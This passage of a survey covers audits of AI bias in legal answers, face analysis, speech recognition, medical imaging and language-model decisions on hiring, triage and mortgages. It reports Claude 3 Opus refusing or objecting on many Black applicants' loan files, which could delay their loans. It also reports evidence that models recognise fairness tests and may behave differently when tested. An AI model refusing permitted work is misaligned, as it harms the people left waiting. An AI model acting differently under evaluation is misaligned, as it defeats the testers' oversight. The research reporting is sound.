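Legal questions also depend on place, because most people need to know about a local court rather than a famous Supreme Court ruling. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, where most federal cases begin. They asked four models questions such as who wrote the opinion and whether the court upheld the earlier decision, then checked the answers against legal databases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time.

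False answers were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for district courts. Among Supreme Court cases, they fell sharply for roughly the tenth of cases most central to the network of citations between rulings. Models did better on the appeals courts covering California and New York than on those in the middle of the country. This resembles the pattern for rare facts in general, but Dahl and colleagues measured a case's prominence by citations, not by the number of documents that discussed it. Contrary to this pattern, the models did worst on the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

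Part of the difference between court levels comes from one task, which asked models to name the court that decided a case. The citation in the prompt revealed the court's level, leaving one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the appeals courts and 94 for the district courts. A model that knew nothing about the cases would therefore guess correctly more often for higher courts. However, this affects only that task and can't explain why models did better on prominent Supreme Court cases than on obscure ones.

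When models could not identify the author of a Supreme Court opinion, they tended to name a few particular justices too often, such as Joseph Story for Llama 2 and John McLean for PaLM 2. When a question falsely assumed that a judge had dissented in a case, the models often described a dissent anyway.

Dahl and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest for people who can't afford a lawyer. These people mostly need information about lower courts, and they are less likely to notice a false premise in their own question or an invented answer. The researchers inferred this from the models' errors. They did not measure harm or observe anyone using a model in a real case.

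All four models are now outdated, and they answered from memory. A legal research tool can copy a judge's name from a database, and Dahl and colleagues expected such tools to soon solve, or at least mask, many of these errors. Interpreting a ruling is harder, and to test it without an answer key, the researchers asked each question twice and counted contradictions, since two conflicting answers cannot both be true. When they asked for a case's central holding, the legal principle it establishes, at least 63% of the queries produced a contradiction. The true error rate could be higher, because the method misses false answers that a model repeats.

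## Audits on test sets: faces, speech, skin and chest X-rays

Auditors run a finished model on examples whose correct answers are known and compare its errors between groups. They don't need to see how the model works, so outsiders can test commercial products this way. But they can rarely tell why a gap exists, because they usually have no access to the training data. The groups in the test may also differ in the quality of their photographs, the severity of their illnesses or the hospitals that treated them.

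### Classifying faces by gender

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test collection and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, from the palest (I) to the darkest (VI). The table gives each program's error rate.

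| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was 93.7% accurate overall but wrong for one in five darker-skinned women. Comparing results by skin colour alone would have hidden part of the problem, because Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men.

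Differences between the countries' official photographs could have caused some of the errors, but the gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South African members. They had no access to the companies' training data, so they could not show that a shortage of darker-skinned women in those data caused the gap.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. The first three companies' improvement shows that the gap was not an unavoidable result of how the faces looked in these photographs. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier, so its improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. Gaps are also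 shrinking in software that estimates age from a face, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

### Recognising faces

Face recognition is a different task, in which software judges whether two photographs show the same person. In a one-to-many search, it compares a new photograph with those in a database, called the gallery, and returns anyone whose similarity score reaches a threshold. A false positive occurs when the person in the new photograph is not in the gallery but the search returns somebody. A false negative occurs when the person is in the gallery but the search does not find them.

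The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its first report on demographic differences, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Some of the photographs had no record of race, so NIST used country of birth instead, and only for 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. Many algorithms developed in the United States falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. NIST did not see the training data, but the developers of these algorithms probably used more Asian faces, which makes the result some of the best audit evidence that underrepresentation matters.

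The gaps remain large in some algorithms, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The test uses a gallery of about 350,000 people from eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who were not in the gallery produced a false match. With one algorithm, roughly 40% of such searches for East Asian women did, a rate about 200 times as high. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women.

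Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the gallery contained more East Asian women (94,115) than eastern European women (27,994). A search for an East Asian woman therefore had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group. False matches between these regions are much rarer than false matches within them, so dividing 200 by 3.4 gives a rough estimate of the difference for a single pair of faces, about 60-fold. NIST also highlights a 19-fold difference for West African women. The gallery contained only 10,675 of them, so the same calculation raises that difference to about 50-fold. These estimates assume that the algorithm compares the new photograph with each gallery photograph separately, which some algorithms do not do.

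A tiny error rate per comparison can become a large one in a search, which compares one face with many. In NIST's invented example, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Comparisons of two different women produce a false match once in 100,000 times, comparisons of two different men once in 10 million, and a woman never matches a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then produces a false match with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or 18%. For a man, the probability is 0.8%, although men make up four fifths of the gallery.

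False positives vary more between groups than false negatives, and they are generally more common for women, African and Asian faces, and the very young and the old. One algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

NIST gives different explanations for the two kinds of error. False negatives depend heavily on photography. A camera may underexpose dark skin, for example, or photograph a very tall person from the wrong angle. False positives vary between groups even with excellent photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that this happens when an algorithm's similarity scores are generally higher for one group than for another, and that underrepresentation in the training data can be the cause. At a shared threshold, the group with higher scores gets more false positives but fewer false negatives,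 like group B in the earlier two-scanner example. NIST also blames developers for not training algorithms to equalise false positive rates, but its tests can't separate that cause from a lack of diverse data.

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, reported a similar pattern in its test of an algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. At a lower threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

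The software dated from 2020, and its maker had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The audit's results therefore apply to the version the police were using, rather than to what the company could sell them in 2025. The Home Office had bought a replacement that it said had no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

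### Transcribing speech

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples but fewer than 2% of the white speakers'.

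The researchers also compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large, so they concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and other features of the sound rather than with vocabulary or grammar. Koenecke suspects that the developers relied too heavily on recordings of white Americans, but the companies did not disclose their training data. Regional differences may also have contributed to the gap, because the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers came from North Carolina, New York State and Washington, D.C.

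The average number of wrong words does not capture every kind of mistake. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found that OpenAI's Whisper system invented whole phrases in about 1% of recordings, and did so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The researchers suspect that these speakers' longer pauses contributed to the errors. If so, people with the same dialect and accent could still get transcripts of different quality because some pause longer.

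### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an influential medical audit, measured how often models that read chest X-rays declared a patient free of disease when the records listed at least one finding. These errors were more common among women, younger patients, Black and Hispanic patients, and people insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the error rate differed by 12 percentage points between the best and worst of four groups defined by race and sex.

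The groups with more missed diagnoses tended to have fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore argued that the models were biased toward labeling these patients healthy, rather than simply less accurate for them. Using the same threshold for every group also produces this pattern when one group's scores are lower than another's.

Several researchers questioned what the audit had measured, and Lotfinia and colleagues summarise two of the replies. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that differences in disease prevalence and label quality complicate the comparison. Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to a group.

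In principle, the rate of missed diagnoses does not depend on how common disease is, but labeling errors can make the rate look higher in a group where fewer patients are ill. Suppose the software that extracts labels from doctors' reports marks 2% of healthy patients as ill and makes no other mistakes. In a group of 1,000 patients with 500 ill, the software labels 510 as ill, and a model that is always right will appear to miss 10 of them, or 2%. In a group of 1,000 with 200 ill, there are more healthy patients to mislabel, so the software labels 216 as ill, and the same model will appear to miss 16 of them, or 7%.

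Disease rates differ between groups in these collections. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, 18.3% of Black patients' X-rays had labels for an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of white patients'. It also reports an average AUPRC gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst racial groups across four conditions. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the condition's base rate, so groups with different base rates can have different scores even if the model ranks their patients equally well. The 8.7-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the model ranks patients better in some groups than in others.

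Mottez and colleagues doubt that poor labels caused the gap they found, because eight radiologists disagreed about equally often on white and Asian patients' X-rays. That comparison included only 51 Asian patients, and they give no figure for Black patients. Measuring disagreement between radiologists also can't detect the errors software makes when it extracts diagnoses from written reports.

In the published version of *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues found that AUROC differed by only 0.01 or 0.02 between racial groups, while sensitivity differed by 5 to 7 percentage points and false positive rates by 3 to 8. Most of the apparent disadvantage was therefore in error rates at the decision threshold rather than in how well the models ranked patients, but they tested only two labels with one kind of network. Resampling the test patients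 to make the groups more similar in size, age and disease prevalence reduced some of the differences in error rates.

### How chance produces a gap

Audits often report the difference between the best and worst groups, which tends to exaggerate small or non-existent gaps. Suppose a model is right for exactly 75% of people in every group, and an auditor tests 100 people from each. Chance alone produces an average difference of about five percentage points between two groups, and about nine between the best and worst of four. Because this difference can't be negative, averaging it over repeated audits doesn't bring it to zero.

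A test that treats each image as a separate patient overstates its precision. If one patient has 20 X-rays with the same unusual feature, a model may make the same mistake on all 20, and the test will count these as 20 independent errors. Lotfinia and colleagues showed the effect by shuffling the recorded races among patients, so that any gap could come only from chance. A test that counted images found a significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, when it should have done so only 5% of the time. When they resampled whole patients instead, the rate was 5.2%.

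### Ranking and thresholds in 133 models

Lotfinia and colleagues then used the better method to test whether the pattern Glocker and colleagues had seen was general. They trained and tested 133 models on 702,206 images from ten public collections. In each model, an encoder, usually a network already trained on other images, produced a representation of each picture, and a simple classifier used it to detect one condition. Pairing nine encoders with 13 chest X-ray findings gave 117 models, and the other 16 were for skin or eye images. Each model had a single threshold, set to catch 80% of true cases in a separate set of images.

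Only two of the X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, recorded race. The table shows the differences between racial groups within each hospital, with medians taken across the 117 models.

| Best-minus-worst difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC difference | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUROC difference | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC difference expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
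| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median difference in false positive rate expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

A 12-point difference means that, for every 100 X-rays without the finding, a model raises 12 more false alarms in the worst group than in the best. The gap was sometimes much larger when the researchers combined data from all the hospitals. One model for collapsed lungs falsely flagged 34% of clear X-rays from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients.

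Combining data from different hospitals can also create a misleading racial gap in how well models rank patients. In the combined data, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 models. But all of the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and 77% of the Asian ones came from CheXpert, so a difference between the two hospitals could look like a difference between races.

In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity, meaning the largest share of missed cases, in 60 models. That is twice as many models as the researchers would expect if the two rates were unrelated. For Hispanic patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13% of clear X-rays and 50% of those with the finding. For white patients of the same age, they flagged 28% and 70%. If each group's scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to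 AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78. The models would then separate clear X-rays from those with the finding about equally well in both groups, but they would give Hispanic patients lower scores and so miss their illnesses more often. This fits the direction of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' findings, although no racial difference in sensitivity was significant within either hospital.

The absence of significant AUROC differences makes very large gaps in ranking between groups unlikely, but moderate gaps remain possible. In MIMIC-CXR, an observed difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, even before the researchers corrected for the number of models they tested. In a separate check, they added random noise to one group's scores. Their test detected the resulting AUROC gap only 25% of the time when it was typically 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was typically 0.078.

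### What changing the encoder did

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether a different encoder would remove the gap. They trained 22 encoders with various methods and data, some on a set with 5,576 X-rays from each of five racial categories. Within hospitals, the typical difference in false positive rates was 9.6 points with the racially balanced encoders and 8.9 points with those trained on the original mix. An untrained encoder with random settings gave a difference of 9.3 points. None of the resulting 299 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital.

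These results suggest that the encoders' training data were not the main cause of the gap. The classifiers' training data could also have contributed, because the researchers balanced only the encoders' data and left the classifiers to learn from the original mix of patients. Differences in the patients' illnesses, the images or the labels could also have shifted the scores. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that hospitals that find such a gap examine the threshold for each group before retraining the model, but they did not test whether group-specific thresholds would work.

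Similarly, AUROC differed significantly between the sexes in only one of five X-ray collections, PadChest from Spain. Seven of the eight affected models detected enlarged hearts and had a higher AUROC for women. By contrast, AUROC varied significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so no choice of thresholds could fully equalise error rates across age groups without making results worse for some of them.

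Age also explained most of an apparent gap by insurance. AUROC differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 models, but in none once the researchers compared people of similar ages. People aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of X-rays from patients on Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, but only 28% of those from patients on Medicaid. Someone comparing insurance groups without considering age could easily mistake an effect of age for one of poverty.

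### Skin and eye images

Dermatology offers stronger evidence that models rank cases less accurately in some groups. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested three models on 656 photographs of biopsy-diagnosed skin lesions. The models' AUROCs for detecting malignant lesions were 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15 lower on the darkest skin types than on the lightest.

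Some of the gap may come from the mix of diseases. Among common diseases, the differences were 0.02, 0.09 and 0.13. Dermatologists who looked at the same photographs also had lower sensitivity on dark skin, by 44 percentage points, compared with 46 points for the largest gap among the models. The cancers on dark skin may have been harder to recognise from a photograph, or both the dermatologists and the models may have had too little experience with them. If developers use dermatologists' visual diagnoses as labels, the models can also learn the dermatologists' mistakes.

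The test set was small for comparing AUROC, which measures ranking, between groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed the published figures, they estimated that chance alone would produce an average AUROC difference of about 0.05 between groups of this size, and none of the models' AUROC differences was statistically significant. The differences in sensitivity were clearer, and were significant for two of the three models on the full set. The third model had the largest AUROC gap but a sensitivity gap of only four points, so its error rates at the threshold gave little sign of its ranking problem.

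Combining studies can reveal a gap that each is too small to establish on its own. In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) pooled results by skin tone from six studies. AUROC was 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, a statistically significant difference.

The pooled studies may have differed in more than skin tone. Tjiu and Lu also found an AUROC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 for smartphone images. If more of the images of dark skin came from smartphones, the camera or clinic could explain some of the gap. The Fitzpatrick groups are also broad, so an average for types IV to VI can hide worse results for the darkest skin.

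Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type in the AUROC, sensitivity or false positive rate of their own eight skin-lesion models. But only 689 of their test images showed the two darkest types, and an AUROC difference typically had to exceed 0.074 to count as significant. Their test could easily have missed a true gap of 0.07, so this finding does not contradict the pooled result.

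The results for eyes were similarly inconclusive. Eight models for detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, were tested on retinal images from 3,000 patients. No difference by race, ethnicity or sex was significant, but only 422 patients were Black and 244 were Asian. The comparison by ethnicity included 104 Hispanic patients, so an AUROC difference had to be nearly 0.10 to be significant. Differences by age were large enough to detect. The false positive rate typically differed between age groups by 42 percentage points for the eye models and 32 points for the skin models.

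### Audits that find no gap

Other audits have also found no consistent gap, but many were too small to rule one out. *Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis* (Fredlund Blixt and Bjällmark, 2026) compared heart measurements made by commercial software from ultrasound scans with cardiologists' reports for 95 women and 88 men at a Swedish hospital. The size of the software's errors did not differ significantly by sex for five of the seven measurements. Of the other two, one was less accurate for men and the other for women.

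The software's ability to tell normal from abnormal values also differed little by sex, with AUROC gaps between 0.017 and 0.048. The largest gap was for the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, on which the software scored 0.98 for women and 0.93 for men. About 30 people of each sex had an abnormally low value, and with groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 0.08. Fredlund Blixt and Bjällmark found no systematic difference between the sexes, but they call for larger studies to confirm this. They also excluded four women and nine men whose scans the software could not process. If such failures are more common in one sex, comparing only the successful scans will miss that disadvantage.

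When errors are rare, finding no significant difference between groups can be weak evidence that a system works equally well for them. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (Mathur, McNally and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in sensitivity by race, age or breast density among 202 patients. The software missed two of 39 breast cancers. Asian women made up 13% of the patients, so about five of the cancers were theirs if they had cancer at the average rate. Missing one of those five would lower sensitivity for Asian women from 100% to 80%, but an audit this small could not distinguish that drop from chance.

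Literature reviews do not always solve the problem of small samples. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 publications and reported that several had found worse performance for minority patients. But some of the 27 did not compare a model's accuracy between races, including one on waiting times in children's emergency departments. The review also did not pool the results statistically, so it can't show how large the gaps are or whether the smaller studies agree, allowing for chance.

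## Experiments that change only the person described to a language model

An audit on a test set compares different people, whose photographs or illnesses may also differ. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by submitting the same file several times and changing only what it reveals about the person, such as their name, stated race, income or writing style. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from that change. Economists had already tested employers this way by sending them matching CVs under names common among Black or white Americans.

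Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Each model decided whether to call back invented applicants for about 6,000 real jobs, and the two applicants in each of 24,024 pairs differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. It called back only the applicant with a white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with a Black-sounding name in 443. Its callback rate was therefore 2.1 percentage points higher for white-sounding names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment found among human employers.

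A paired test measures whether a model treats people differently, not whether its answers are right, so a model that approved every loan would pass. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain and choose painkillers. On six emergency cases, a small version of Llama 3.2 rated the pain in each case the same whoever the patient was. On 50 other cases, its opioid decisions matched those of the clinician who wrote the cases only 5% of the time.

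Most models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change even when the patient's file does not. When Young and Matthews sent Gemma 3 the same file twice, its decision about strong opioids differed in 18% of pairs. When they also changed the patient's race or sex, it differed in 19%. Without the 18% for comparison, someone might attribute the whole 19% to race or sex.

### Emergency patients and patient messages

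In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 emergency cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. The researchers gave nine other models each case once with no social description of the patient and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income". The models judged how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

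The largest differences concerned mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for the same patient with no description, and 41% more likely for a transgender man. Differences in urgency ratings were much smaller. Across the nine models, describing a patient as Black, homeless or transgender raised the chance of an "urgent" rating by less than two percentage points.

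The version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 used 1,000 cases, half of them real, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the study's 1.7 million answers showed similar patterns in all nine models. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

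Not all of these differences mean worse care, because some of the descriptions are medically relevant. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, and a doctor can't send them home to rest. According to the review, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences, but comparing the answers with those for a patient with no such description can't by itself show whether a difference reflects a stereotype or a sensible adjustment. When the symptoms are the same, a patient's race gives a doctor much less reason than homelessness does to change the treatment.

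Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed how patients wrote instead of who they were. They used nine kinds of change to represent six vulnerable patient groups. According to MIT News, these included swapping or removing gender markers, adding colourful or uncertain language, and inserting typing errors and extra spaces. The researchers tested four models on cases that clinicians had already answered, so they could measure accuracy as well as differences in treatment. Even extra white space meaningfully changed the models' responses. Medical Economics reports that, in follow-up work, changes in style or tone did not affect human clinicians' judgement. Typing errors or an unsure tone could therefore change the advice a patient gets from a model but not from a doctor.

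In November 2026, Young and Matthews ran a larger test on 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and found much less bias. American doctors have tended to give patients from racial minorities less treatment for pain, so a model that copied medical practice would do the same. Earlier researchers had found differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, using the same collection of cases from which Young and Matthews took their 50. But none of Young and Matthews's 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Six passed a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients.

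On the 50 cases, average pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and for some groups the gap in how often a model offered the drug could be as large as about 16 percentage points. The model used mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. For the white man, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

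Other medical tests have found larger effects. Young and Matthews cite FairMedQA, in which the accuracy of 12 models differed by 3 to 19 points between demographic groups. They also cite a test of emergency triage that took account of patients' actual outcomes. In that test, models changed patients' priority in harmful ways when the description mentioned homelessness, drug use or a psychiatric history, but not when it mentioned race or insurance.

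### Mortgage applications

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made three versions of each, with different credit scores. They labelled each version "Black" or "White" and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. In later experiments, they replaced the label with a name or city, or added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision".

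| What the application revealed | Black applicants' approval rate | Black applicants' interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City (most Black compared with least Black in the state) | no significant difference | 0.06 points higher |
| Stated race, with the instruction to use no bias | no significant difference | 0.14 points higher |

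Stating that an applicant was Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. The gap was wider for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved than a white applicant with the same score. Bowen and colleagues estimate that on an average loan, the higher interest rate would cost that applicant about $35,700 extra over 30 years.

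Differences in default risk do not seem to justify the gap. In a separate sample of 1,000 loans that lenders had approved, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. Models that were told the borrowers' real races still assigned higher interest rates to Black borrowers after the researchers adjusted for credit quality.

Stating that an applicant was Black raised the interest rate in all eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested, but its effect on approvals varied more. The larger Llama 3 model approved almost everyone, so there was little room for approval rates to differ by race. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but for only 74% of Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts. When the researchers allowed longer replies, its replies often included objections to using race in the decision. In an automated system, such refusals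 could delay Black applicants' loans, even if they look principled.

The simple instruction removed the approval gap in GPT-4 Turbo and cut the interest gap by 60%. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, cutting the approval gap by about 70% and the interest gap by about 30%. Later results suggest that such instructions are unreliable. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 applications that lenders had denied. They submitted each application twice, once with details of its real neighbourhood, which had many minority residents, and once with details of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area.

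Llama 3.1 8B's denial rate was on average 12 percentage points higher for applications from minority neighbourhoods. It denied 54.7% of applications for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was white. Telling it to ignore the neighbourhood's makeup reduced the average gap to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. Asking Qwen2.5 7B to be fair and obey the law increased its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

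Agarwal and colleagues did not use the models' usual prompt format, which may have made the instructions less effective. The prompts also lacked credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application. The researchers allowed the two neighbourhoods' incomes to differ by up to 10%, so some of the gap could be a response to income rather than race.

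Mistral 7B denied applications from the two kinds of neighbourhood almost equally often, but it gave more reasons when the neighbourhood had many minority residents. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it listed "other", a reason too vague for an applicant to correct or dispute, for 51% of the versions with a Hispanic neighbourhood and 8% of those with a white one.

### Dialect and hypothetical verdicts

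A person's way of writing can suggest their race without a name or label. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the writers (*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, 2024). The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

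No court used these models to sentence anyone, and a real trial would involve far more evidence than one short statement. The experiment tested whether dialect alone could change a decision, not how often a model would wrongly condemn someone. The models are now outdated.

Hofmann later helped Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) test newer models on everyday advice. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, they sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer or landlord was breaking the law. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement, none of which should have changed the right answer.

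Different signals often led to opposite conclusions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal showed an advantage for Black users while another showed a disadvantage, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. A researcher who used only one signal would have found a gap in a different direction from the majority of signals 32% of the time. With dialect as the signal, the direction differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations.

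The signals also differ in how clearly they indicate race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of users as Black when the prompt stated that they were, 9% to 36% when they had typically Black names, depending on the list of names, and about 10% when they wrote in African American English. A test that uses names may therefore find no gap because the model has not associated the name with a race.

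A model can treat a person differently without identifying their race. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Dialect alters a question's grammar and wording as well as suggesting who wrote it. If the grammar changes the answer, a Black user still gets different advice, but training the model to ignore race might not fix the problem.

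### What tests of newer models found

In hiring, the racial gap has shrunk or changed direction. Gao and colleagues found that nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, while the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, but most later models favoured women.

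*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated each file, accepted or rejected it, and ranked it against three others. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was significant after correction. In hiring and lending, files with Black-sounding names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white-sounding names, but this difference was not significant after correction.

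A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names indicating different races, the models always ranked them equally. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Both rates were the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the models may have recognised the test because the applications were otherwise identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also had the models rank applications of varying quality, moving the names between them so that no race had better applications overall. Only 2% of answers then described the request as a fairness test, and there was still no significant racial gap. In hiring, the results were precise enough to rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places, in a ranking of four, for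 Black-sounding names.

Small mistakes in the design can create a false gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black-sounding names scored about 0.4 points lower than white-sounding ones on the five-point scale, because the researchers had mistakenly put more of the Black-sounding names on weaker applications. The gap disappeared when they compared scores for the two groups of names on the same applications.

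Even these careful tests are far from normal use. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 invented files in each field and required single-number answers, whereas in practice a model might write a long assessment that a loan officer or doctor then reads. The files came from *AgentFairBench* (2026), whose experts agreed on 92% of lending decisions but only 67% of triage decisions, so the right answer was often unclear.

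The same model can also favour different groups in different tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black-sounding names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, at three percentage points. In Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage test, it had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods. The tests used different signals as well as different tasks, but a lender can't rely on a good result from a hiring test.

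### Whether the effects come from pretraining text

Researchers usually attribute these effects to pretraining text. If people online often associate a dialect with crime, a model that learns to predict their words may learn the association too. This is plausible, but a paired test can't confirm it because the test changes only the prompt, not the training text. Researchers could test it by removing the relevant passages and retraining the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia facts. That would be harder for a prejudice, which may be spread across millions of passages that never state it outright. Most companies also keep their training text private, although the text used to train OLMo 2 is public.

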